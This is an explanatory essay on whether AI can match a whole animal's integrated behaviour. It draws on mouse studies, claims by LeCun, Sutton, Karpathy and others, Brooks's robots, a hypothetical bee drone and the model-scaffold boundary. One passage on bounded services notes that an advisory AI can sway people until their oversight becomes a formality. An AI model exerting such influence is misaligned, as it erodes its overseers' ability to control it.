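# Can AI yet match the integrated behaviour of a whole animal?

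## What would it take for an AI to match a whole animal?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and neuroscience often compare machines with animals, because animals are the only autonomous agents known to cope with the open world. The comparison usually concerns everyday tasks such as getting food, avoiding danger and adapting to changes in the environment. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, gives the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day.

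The mouse finds its way from the nest to the pantry and back, tells food from packaging, keeps clear of the cat, and remembers which shelf had the oats. It avoids whatever made it sick last week, and decides each night whether it is hungry enough to cross an open floor. None of these is very remarkable on its own, but the mouse does them all with one brain and one body, and nobody steps in when something goes wrong.

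### What the mouse is doing

Laboratory studies give some idea of how well mice do these things. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice roam a complex maze, where each animal made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After ten rewards, the mice could make correct ten-bit choices, which is like picking one option out of 1,024. They learned about a thousand times faster than mice do in the usual laboratory task, a long series of choices between two options.

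Much of this learning seems to need no reward. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a labyrinth that they could rearrange. Within hours, mice learned a complex route after a few rewards and applied the solution to similar problems. Computer modelling suggests that they had learned much of the layout before they found the first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain structures usually credited with rapid learning and memory, explored less efficiently and so started more slowly, but they still learned the task and remembered it for weeks.

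*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice learned the shortest route to a shelter while exploring freely, before they had met any threat. When a threat came, they tended to take that route.

Mice also learn from a single bad meal, even when they get sick well after eating it. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, thirty minutes later, an injection that made them ill. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavour strongly avoided it, while those that had already drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water. So mice can link illness to a taste from half an hour earlier, and their memory of past meals determines whether they do.

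Weighing hunger against fear is perhaps the clearest case of abilities working together. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, trained mice to fetch drops of liquid food far from a shelter. They then added a fake predator that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, though it could not reach the mouse. Well-fed mice then collected almost nothing, while hungry mice kept foraging. Appetite alone does not explain the gap, because both groups spent about as long in the foraging area on each trip when the predator was absent. The well-fed mice spent clearly less time there than the hungry ones only when it was present.

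The groups were small (nine hungry mice and eight well-fed ones), but the same hungry mice also spent longer examining an unfamiliar object when no food was involved. Kamath and colleagues traced this to brain cells that become active in hunger and dampen a dopamine signal linked to threat. Conversely, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, note that perceived danger suppresses eating even in hungry animals. Experimenters often study one drive at a time for simplicity, but according to *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, drives probably never work in isolation but compete for expression.

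### Parts, wholes and repertoires

A *component* is a system, or part of one, that does one kind of thing, such as recognising images or planning moves. An *integrated agent* is one system that perceives, acts, remembers, learns and chooses among its own goals over a long time, with each ability informing the others. This last condition matters most, since a machine with a camera, a route planner and a database is not an integrated agent if what the camera picks up never changes what the planner does. An animal's *behavioural repertoire* is the full range of things it does in its normal life, which for a mouse includes nesting, grooming, mating and fighting as well as foraging.

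Integration comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agents by seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning and self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. An agent can have more or less of each. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a spot on a reef has a little of several, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton hold that the capacities form a connected kind because together they let a system pursue a goal across time and changing circumstances. It is disputed whether AI has so far improved only the separate capacities or also their integration.

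### Three meanings of "match"

People who say that an AI has matched an animal may have quite different things in mind.

The least demanding standard is *equal scores on chosen tasks*. Someone picks a task, measures how well real animals do it (the *animal baseline*) and checks whether the AI does as well. The result is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how the AI would do on other tasks. This is a serious gap for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, calls current systems' capabilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A maze-solving program may have no other ability, whereas a mouse that can learn a maze can also feed itself and flee.

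A harder standard is *the same range of behaviour in one system*. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, propose an "embodied Turing test" along these lines. In the original test, which the mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1950, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Each artificial animal is compared only with its own species, so the test avoids ranking species against each other. The comparison would be based on the ethogram, a biologist's catalogue of a species' behaviour.

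Requiring an AI to be "indistinguishable" from an animal is arguably too strict a test of capability. A machine that fed itself, kept safe and found its way as well as a mouse would fail if it moved unlike any living thing, as would a machine that did everything much better than a mouse. It seems enough for one system to handle the animal's full range of behaviour at least as well as the animal does.

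The remaining meaning is *the same inner workings*. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A model may differ from a mouse's brain only as much as one mouse's brain differs from another's. Researchers record brain activity in several animals under the same conditions, then calculate how much each pair of animals differs and how much the model's internal activity differs from each animal's. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of results and the model's differences from the animals are not systematically larger than the animals' differences from each other. Feather and colleagues also require the model's behaviour to match.

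A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. An artificial mouse with a full repertoire might work nothing like a real mouse inside, because, as Feather and colleagues stress, entirely different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Models of the mouse visual cortex already reach nearly 90% of the agreement found between one animal and another, but a model of the visual cortex cannot forage or run from a cat. A program can also beat every mouse in a maze without having a mouse's repertoire or anything resembling its brain. The phrase "a whole animal" best fits the middle standard, the range of behaviour in one system.

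None of the three standards depends on what the system feels. A robot that breaks off exploring to recharge its battery is handling competing goals, whether or not it feels anything when the battery runs low. Chai and Railton, who discuss consciousness separately, see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have felt experience, though they add that very little is understood about such experience. They leave open whether an artificial agent would need consciousness or emotion to solve problems as broadly as humans do. Observers can test whether an AI matches an animal's behaviour without settling these questions.

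### The building blocks of current AI

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. It learns a policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as a rule that gives a probability for each possible action, based on the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Someone has to design that reward. Nobody has told the mouse how much danger from the cat to accept for a given amount of oats, although evolution has arguably done something similar.

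A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict text. They usually train it further, partly with RL, to follow instructions and solve tasks. Training adjusts the network's "weights", the strengths of the connections between its simple computing units. On its own, the model only turns an input into an output.

A *scaffold* is the ordinary software around a language model that lets the model act. It supplies tools, memory files and a loop in which the model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then proposes the next action. People usually call the combination of model and scaffold an AI agent.

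A *world model* is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. Zhu warns that researchers use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. A system with no separate part labelled "world model" may still have one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves mathematically that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions.

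*Continual learning* is learning that happens during use and lasts, without a separate training run. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task changes a network's weights in ways that can ruin what it learned before (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Learning in Transition*, 2026). Today's language-model agents mostly keep their weights fixed during use. They therefore tend to repeat the same errors, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).

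Storing experience outside the model can make up for some of this. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights that kept an external memory of verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, the agent's success rate on single attempts was 2.6 times that of a version that could only look things up in a fixed store. The method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. An agent can therefore learn lastingly without changes to its weights, but storage alone is not enough, because an agent can keep a perfect record of its mistakes and still repeat them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes judging memory by whether it improves later actions, measured by comparing an agent that keeps its memory with the same agent after a reset.

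### A checklist for integration

The six questions below turn the definition of an integrated agent into things an observer can check. Most of the answers will be matters of degree. None of the questions requires the agent to have a body, although *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that a body is necessary, if perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But every agreed example is also made of living cells, so the examples alone don't show which shared features are essential.

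1. One system. Does the same system do everything, with its abilities informing one another? It may have parts, as a brain does, but a set of separate programs that an engineer swaps in for each job does not count.
2. Many kinds of task. Does it do different kinds of thing, or many versions of one thing? A thousand mazes are still mazes.
3. Shared memory. Can it use in one activity what it learned in another, as mice flee along routes they learned while exploring?
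4. Lasting learning. Does it do better next week because of what happened today, and better than a copy whose memory someone has wiped?
5. Competing goals. When two needs conflict, does it trade one off against the other, and does the balance shift with its condition, as it does between hungry and well-fed mice?
6. No human rescue. How long does it keep going before a person has to correct it, restart it or pick it up off the floor?

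## What animal levels has AI been said to reach or miss?

People have ranked AI against particular animals since at least the 1980s, usually based on one or two abilities and without a test that could confirm the ranking. Early rankings placed machines at the level of an insect, while those from the 2020s mostly place them below a cat, even though AI improved enormously in between.

### Insects

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years". He wrote that the best machines of his day had minds "more like those of insects than humans". He supported the comparison with a graph of computing power, which put laboratory computers roughly level with insect nervous systems, but he did not list any insect behaviours that machines could match. He seems to have meant the comparison seriously, and as praise, since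 machines had come that far in a few decades.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) briefly claims that the computers of the 1970s had about the computing power of insects and "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". The claim supports his argument that AI's stagnation in the seventies and eighties was no reason to expect failure later. He blames the stagnation on hardware, which was stuck at about a million operations per second when human-like performance needed at least a hundred trillion. That explanation is more persuasive if machines had already done about as well as their hardware allowed. But Bostrom names no insect, program or task, and no computer of the 1970s fed itself, dodged a hand or found a mate, as a housefly does.

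Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, later took these cases and Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots of the same era as a warning. He argued that people can easily see roughly insect-level intelligence in a machine if they expect to see it, rely on loose impressions, look mainly at what AI can already do and never define the claim. He therefore distrusted newer claims of insect-level AI unless their reasoning was open and solid.

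Someone replied that Garfinkel might be taking a figure of speech too literally, because many people used "insect-level intelligence" to mean "pretty dumb". Garfinkel accepted that Bostrom's line might be almost entirely a quip, but thought Moravec had meant something more, though nothing rigorous. Another participant did believe that simulated robots had matched insects, but admitted that this impression came from loosely comparing how the two move, using some videos and a few book chapters as evidence on insects. This is close to what Garfinkel had described, and it suggests that such loose comparisons continued after the 1980s.

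### Cats

Yann LeCun has done most to popularise the opposite kind of claim. He helped found modern neural-network research and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years. In 2023 he said, as quoted by Citi Newsroom, that an AI system could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He concluded that AI still lacked something big needed for even the intelligence of a dog or a cat. He attributed this to training on text alone, saying that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language.

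Loading a dishwasher is an odd test for comparing AI with cats, since cats can't do it either. LeCun presumably meant it as an example of learning a new physical task quickly, which cats do in their own way. His complaint about text also applies less now that developers train many models on images and video as well.

LeCun was more specific in 2024, when he told the Observer that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some degree, all "much better than the biggest LLMs", or large language models (*Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, 2024). That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun answered that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta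 Senior Research* reports this exchange from a Wall Street Journal interview, in which he again credited cats with a model of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The title of his October 2024 lecture at Columbia University called for much the same abilities in AI, plus learning and common sense (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

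LeCun, then, uses "cat" as shorthand for a list of parts that he thinks a mind needs, with the world model at the centre. The list doesn't include a measure of how much of each part a cat has. A language model can write a wedding plan and recall the kings of France, and a cat can do neither. Calling one of them "better at planning" or "better at remembering" therefore means little without specifying what is to be planned or remembered.

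In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He left Meta late that year to build AMI, a firm that works on world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the aim as AI that understands the physical world as a child or an animal does. In Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI has $1.03 billion in funding, and preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 strengthened the theory behind his approach but found that current models are still brittle. None of this work has yet produced an AI that matches a cat.

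Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a similar remark in 2024 in a public conversation with the former British prime minister Tony Blair. Tom's Hardware's *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat* quotes him as saying that AI was "still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system". The headline overstates his assessment, since he put AI below a cat. He was talking about the breadth of one system rather than its best scores, because he said in the same conversation that AI already played games better than the best people in the world.

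According to the article's summary of his view, the main remaining hurdles were planning, memory, tool use and asking good questions. Memory and tool use look different now because scaffolds routinely give language models memory files and tools, although these files may be much less useful to a model than a cat's memory is to a cat. His remark describes the systems of 2024, so it isn't a measurement of those of late 2026.

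### Squirrels

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), said in *Richard Sutton*, an interview published on 26 September 2025, that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language "a small veneer on the surface". Sutton was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and found the opposite of Patel's view obvious. Patel had suggested that AI researchers should study what makes humans special, since no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors.

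This statement is about what scientists should study, not about the level any AI system has reached. Even a machine that outperformed squirrels at everything would not make it true. But Sutton also holds that language models lack most of what a squirrel has, and he named three gaps.

Sutton argues that language models lack goals. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. He also denies that language models have a world model. He argues that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they do not change when events surprise them. He says they do not learn from experience either, by which he means acting, seeing the result and adjusting throughout life. Developers train them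 on examples of what people wrote, whereas nobody gives an animal examples of the right muscle movements.

The agent Sutton wants has four parts. A policy picks actions, and a perception component identifies the agent's situation. A transition model predicts what each action will lead to. A value function estimates how well things are going in the long run, which lets the agent learn before the final result arrives. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and that rise rewards the move that produced it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could sustain a person through ten years of building a company.

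Patel objected that a model trained to solve olympiad problems surely has the goal of solving them. Sutton granted that such a system is in some way given the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, accepts that continual learning through real interaction might be a better route to AI, but calls it absurd to say that language models have no goals and no intelligence. The commentary has the better case on goals. Sutton's description fits a model trained only to predict text, but developers now usually add reinforcement learning, which supplies a reward and therefore, on Sutton's own account, a right and a wrong thing to do. His claim that language models lack world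 models is also too sweeping if they meet the conditions of the proof in *General agents contain world models*. His point about lasting learning holds up better. Patel himself remarked that all mammals seem to learn continually and that AI systems did not.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the company of the programmer John Carmack, to start his own laboratory, Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab aims to build an agent that can run on 20 watts of power, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). On a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed said they want a single design for a mind that keeps learning from its own stream of experience, forms its own abstractions and plans with them.

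They first address catastrophic forgetting. They give every weight in the network its own learning rate, which the network also learns, so that a new example changes a few weights and leaves most of the old knowledge intact. A second method, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply these methods to an existing language model rather than train a new one from scratch.

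The 20-watt target is for a mind with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Javed concedes that this is impossible with current memory chips but hopes it will be achieved in five to ten years. In support, Sutton argues that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which makes it a hundred times better in ten years. To reach 20 watts by then, such a mind would have to be able to run on 2,000 watts today. At the same rate, efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years.

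Sutton spoke more favourably of language models in this conversation, calling them an amazing scientific breakthrough and putting them at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though he did not explain how he got that figure. When one of the hosts pointed out that squirrels cannot prove theorems, he answered that they cannot play chess either, and that such things are easy for computers compared with moving and seeing. He also admires squirrels' problem-solving, because they get into bird feeders whatever obstacles people put in their way.

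### Ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, answered Sutton within a week in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a blog post of 1 October (Karpathy, 2025). He concedes that people shape language models at every stage, by writing the text, curating the examples and tuning the RL tasks. He also concedes that nobody has an algorithm that could be switched on in the world and left to learn everything from experience. He agrees that animals do not learn from labelled right answers, since an animal may watch a demonstration but no other animal moves its limbs for it.

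Karpathy then asks whether such an algorithm exists. People usually offer two examples as evidence that it could, and he accepts neither. The first is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go without any human games, but Go is a small, closed world compared with reality. The second is animals, which Karpathy thinks do not start from scratch. A zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do that if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL system does. Animals inherit much of their ability from evolution through DNA, so a lot of what looks like learning in a young animal is really the brain maturing.

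AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to predict human text from the internet, which gives it a rich starting point that reinforcement learning can then improve on. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". It produces a different kind of mind, which he calls a ghost: an imperfect statistical distillation of what people have written down. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might become less like animals and still change the world. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether AI has reached the level of a cat.

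Karpathy repeated the argument on the same podcast two weeks later, in an interview Patel published on 17 October as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He met a good objection, which was that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore pass on a way of learning more than knowledge, while pretraining, the stage of learning from text, supplies knowledge directly. Karpathy agreed that some "miraculous compression" must be going on, but replied that pretraining also builds circuits for learning from the input the model is given. He would like to keep those circuits and remove some of the knowledge, which he suspects models rely on too heavily.

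The labyrinth mice studied by Rosenberg and colleagues are a problem for both men's views. No mouse is born knowing an artificial maze, so the skill was not inborn like the zebra's ability to run. Yet the mice learned it with only about ten rewards, which hardly looks like learning from a blank slate. Evolution seems to have made mice very good learners, which is roughly Patel's position.

Karpathy returned to the theme in *The space of minds*, a post of 29 November 2025 that Hua lists in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*. He argued that animals are under pressure to be generally capable because failing at any one task can kill them. A language model can fail at counting letters without any such consequence. That would help to explain why AI abilities are so uneven, although many animals survive and breed with a weak sense or a poor skill.

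Karpathy thinks that animal curiosity, play and culture offer ideas worth borrowing, and he attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to his own view. But he rejects the assumption that all minds fall along a single line of progress, with the squirrel at an earlier stage than the mathematician.

### Does the cat have to come first?

Yann LeCun said at an event for the tenth anniversary of Meta's AI research team that AI will probably match a cat or a dog years before it matches a person, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop. Others can easily stretch this into an argument that very advanced AI is impossible until AI can match a cat.

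Mathematical results from late 2026 refute the stretched version of LeCun's forecast, which treats the lack of cat-level AI as evidence that AI cannot do highly advanced work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, although no AI had yet matched a cat. LeCun's own forecast still stands if "human-level" means matching people at everything.

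Sutton's account fits these results better, because he had treated mathematics as a separate case a year earlier. The effect of each step in a proof is known exactly, while a squirrel has to find out which branches will bear its weight. But accepting this distinction also means accepting that AI can become very capable in some areas without the squirrel's abilities.

### Which claims could an experiment refute?

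| Claim | Could an experiment refute it? |
|---|---|
| Machines had insect-level intelligence (Moravec, Bostrom) | No. Neither named a species or a task. |
| AI cannot quickly learn to load a dishwasher (LeCun) | Yes. Give a robot an unfamiliar kitchen and ten minutes of teaching. |
| Cats plan and remember better than language models (LeCun) | Only after someone chooses tasks that both can attempt. |
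| Cat-level AI will come before human-level AI (LeCun) | Only after someone defines both levels. |
| AI is below the cat "as a general system" (Hassabis) | In principle. It needs a list of what cats do and one system that tries all of it. |
| Language models do not learn lastingly from use (Sutton) | Yes. Compare a used system with a freshly reset copy. |
| Understanding a squirrel is most of understanding a human (Sutton) | No. Nobody can measure "most". |
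| AI may grow more animal-like or less so (Karpathy) | No. Every outcome fits. |

Sutton also said in the Sequoia Capital podcast that no AI system had yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed that there was probably a counterexample. A well-known one is MuZero, a DeepMind program that Patel had brought up with him in 2025, which learns a model of the game it is playing and uses it to search ahead. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. The narrower claim is more interesting but harder to refute, because people would first have to agree on what counts as an abstraction and whether the system discovered it.

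Hassabis's remark comes closest to addressing whole-animal behaviour, and it would take the most work to test. An experimenter would have to decide whether hunting counts for more than grooming, whether a simulated body is acceptable, and how many failures a "general system" may have before it ranks below a cat. The test cannot require success at every task, because a cat that never learned to hunt would still count as a cat.

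## Is AI progress the improvement of separate parts?

AI can beat the best human players at games and still rank below a cat, as Demis Hassabis held, if the cat's advantage lies mainly in how its abilities combine. Many sceptics hold some version of this view, which one could call the components argument. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. Much of an animal's competence comes from how its abilities work together.
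2. A typical advance in AI improves one ability, which researchers measure apart from the rest.
3. Abilities that improve separately do not start working together by themselves.
4. So AI could improve at every ability on a list and still be no nearer to a whole animal.

A sharper sense of smell would barely help the mouse in the pantry if smell did not affect which shelf it climbed to. This shows only that parts can improve without the animal's behaviour improving much. Better parts may still have brought AI much closer to matching an animal, and the argument does not show otherwise.

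### The whole iguana

The argument is older than modern neural networks. In *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed modelling a complete simple animal instead of one part of human ability (Dennett, 1978).

Thirty years later, researchers were still arguing about whether to model real animals or made-up ones. In the subtitle of *Animals Versus Animats*, Webb (2009) asked why researchers did not model the real iguana. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, agreed that modelling particular species was important, but thought that models of made-up creatures could also be relevant to biology. Models of real species are more useful for judging whether AI matches an animal, because researchers can compare them with the living animal.

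The roboticist Rodney Brooks did the most to put the idea into practice. His *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, written around 1990, set the goal of robots that work unaided for long periods in places not built for them. He thought it dangerous to study intelligence apart from a robot's sensors, motors and power supply, because a choice about any of these affects the others. Bryson (2006), who was a graduate student on one of his projects, recalls in *The attentional spotlight* that the group planned to build an insect, then an iguana, then a cat and, if that worked, possibly a human.

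Brooks's method, the subsumption architecture, builds a robot's intelligence from many simple modules that interact only in very restricted ways. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he traces the idea to a month he spent stuck in a house in Thailand. His robot arms needed huge calculations to move without hitting anything, yet an insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons. He concluded that animals must connect sensing to action by short, quick routes, and that evolution adds new circuits on top of the old ones without rewiring them.

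The robots could do some of what an insect can do. One with six legs learned to walk by getting negative feedback whenever it fell over, and another made rough maps of indoor spaces from very noisy sonar. Brooks and a colleague also copied a biologist's model of how hormones control a lobster's behaviour, in which one chemical signal biases many circuits at once. Their robot reproduced seven of the model's eight properties. This was a real attempt to join abilities together, and the signal's effect resembles the way hunger changes a mouse's response to danger.

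The group never got to the iguana. In 1993 it began work on Cog, a humanoid robot. The official reasons, given in *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993), were that there was plausibly enough computing power for the first time, and that a human-like body would let the group test the theory that abstract thought grows out of bodily experience. "Physical grounding is critical," Brooks told MIT News. Bryson adds a more personal reason. After a hard fight for tenure, Brooks decided during a sabbatical in 1992 that he had only one more big fight in him, so he would go straight to human intelligence, and make the task easier by aiming for that of a two-year-old. The two accounts are compatible, and in neither had the group finished the insect before starting on Cog.

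Dennett joined the team building the robot Cog. *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994) describes it as a life-size torso on a fixed stand, with two arms and eyes that could shift their gaze about three times a second, compared with four or five for a person. Cog was meant to have a long artificial infancy and learn from experience. According to Bryson, it fell far short of the team's hopes for testing Dennett's ideas about the mind.

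Part of the trouble was that the subsumption architecture allowed no memory that the whole robot could use, and each module stored little more than which of a few preset states it was in. But Bryson writes that perception turned out to require a great deal of stored knowledge. A two-year-old, who is still forming categories, must also store a lot of experience before that experience has any specialised use.

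This history gives the components argument only partial support. The lack of shared memory was a failure to join abilities together, but perception was also weak in itself. Around 1990 Brooks named perception as the main practical problem in building even a single behaviour. Some fifteen years later, Spinney quoted him in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* as saying that the field had become "pretty good at navigation", while a toddler's skill at recognising objects was still one of his career goals. So the attempt to build whole creatures stalled partly because good components were lacking, and neural networks have since provided much better ones.

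### An artificial bee

Someone commenting online on a 2021 study of bees and AI proposed a test that uses the better components now available. Engineers would combine existing machine-learning programs, for instance to make a drone that behaves like a bee, and see how much of a bee's behaviour they could reproduce.

Suppose engineers want to build a drone that behaves like a honeybee, and they start with five parts. A vision network recognises flowers, a navigation program tracks the direction and distance home, and a flight controller keeps the drone in the air. A learning program records which colours and scents have come with nectar. A communication program replaces the waggle dance, which a returning forager uses to show its nestmates where to find food. The engineers can build some version of each part, but all five then have to control one drone together.

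The drone's parts run at different speeds. The flight controller has to make many corrections a second, while recognising a flower may take longer. If the drone flies at five metres a second and the vision network needs a fifth of a second, the drone moves a metre before the network produces a result. It could slow down wherever flowers are likely, but the information about where to expect them is stored in the learning program.

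Memory causes similar trouble. When a gust pushes the drone sideways, the flight controller corrects for it. The navigation program needs the same information, or its estimate of the way home will be wrong. That error would then carry over into the dance, and other drones would search the wrong field. A useful dance also has to combine the flowers' location with how much nectar they gave, but these facts are in different programs. Engineers who built the programs separately would have had no reason to connect them.

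A creature with many behaviours also has to handle conflicting goals, and Brooks set three conditions for it. It should not switch rapidly between inconsistent behaviours or run two that ruin each other. Its behaviour should suit the situation, so it should recharge when its battery is low and not when it is full. And it should get its overall job done.

A fixed rule that a low battery always overrides foraging might break any of these conditions. At the threshold, the drone might turn for home, find that flying downwind uses less power than expected, turn back to the flowers, and then turn for home again. With a more cautious threshold, it might never reach the distant meadow where the best flowers are. The right balance also changes with the animal's condition.

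To learn from a failure, the system must also work out what caused it. If the drone comes home empty, the vision network may have mistaken a leaf for a flower, the navigation program may have led it to the wrong place, or another forager may have got there first. If the system picks the wrong cause, it may change a part that was working.

Engineers can solve each of these problems once they know about it, for example with a shared memory or a program that settles conflicts, but finding the problems is the hard part. Brooks admitted that researchers in his field had no tools for predicting which conflicts would arise when they combined behaviours, and did not know how well their methods would scale. Five parts make ten possible pairs, and ten parts make 45. Most pairs may need no special link, but engineers have to find out which ones do.

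Testing a part on its own can also mislead. Brooks mentions a robot whose compass showed north in a different direction in different parts of the building, though always in the same direction in the same place. It was a poor compass, but a robot that remembered the reading for each place could have used it to tell where it was. Similarly, Brooks complained that computer vision had spent twenty years on recognising objects, when a moving creature mostly needs to pick out whatever matters for its current task.

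The drone does not need to be perfect to match a bee, because animals don't always integrate their behaviours well either. Brooks concluded that real creatures are "by no means bug free". An animal caught between two suitable behaviours sometimes does a third, unsuitable one, which biologists call a displacement activity.

### The join between a model and its scaffold

The most important boundary in today's language-model agents is between the model and its scaffold. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this boundary the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division between mind and body, but uses the phrase only for software design.

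The scaffold determines which tools exist, when to stop, how often to retry after an error, and what goes into memory and in what form. The model receives this information only if the scaffold writes it into the model's input as text or code, and it can act only by producing text that the scaffold can read. If such a model were flying the bee drone, it would receive information about the gust only if a programmer had included wind in the model's input.

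Brains work differently, according to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing. Other circuits choose between competing actions, correct movements that go wrong, or broadcast signals that adjust motivation and learning across the brain. Each has its own internal state, so the spinal cord can manage the muscles without information about where the animal is going. But the circuits constantly influence one another, without first having to put hunger or uncertainty into words. Prediction evolved in brains because it improves action, whereas a language model learns to predict before it learns to act.

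The paper compares three designs, which differ in how much of the control sits outside the learned model.

In *bounded services*, the AI plans, forecasts or checks work, and people decide what to do. This keeps people in charge and avoids machines that act on their own for long periods. But a system that cannot act can still influence people through its advice, and they may come to rely on it so much that their oversight becomes a formality. A bounded service is a poor candidate for matching a whole animal because it leaves the acting to people.

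*Cartesian agents* divide control between a learned model and an engineered scaffold, as most current language-model agents do. They get a big head start from human text and code, which contain the results of much human trial and error. Developers can also add a tool, log every step or withdraw a permission without retraining the model.

Such agents are fragile where the model meets its scaffold. Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the layout of a memory file can change what the agent does on the same task, and errors can build up over a long job. A poor scaffold may also make a model seem less capable than it is, so that a minor repair greatly improves its performance. This makes such agents hard to evaluate, and an animal test could easily end up measuring the scaffold instead of the model.

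*Integrated agents*, in the paper's sense, learn to do most of the controlling themselves. They learn what to remember, when to stop, how to recover from mistakes and which action to prefer, and they keep adjusting to the consequences of their actions. Examples are the game-playing program MuZero and vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Integrated agents are expected to behave more robustly where there is plenty of feedback. But varied practice data is expensive, useful world models are hard to learn when much of the world is out of sight, and outsiders have fewer places to inspect or block what the agent does.

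The paper's meaning of "integrated" mainly concerns where control is located, so a system can be integrated in this sense and still have a tiny behavioural repertoire. MuZero, for example, plans with what it has learned, but it has no hunger to weigh against danger and can only play games.

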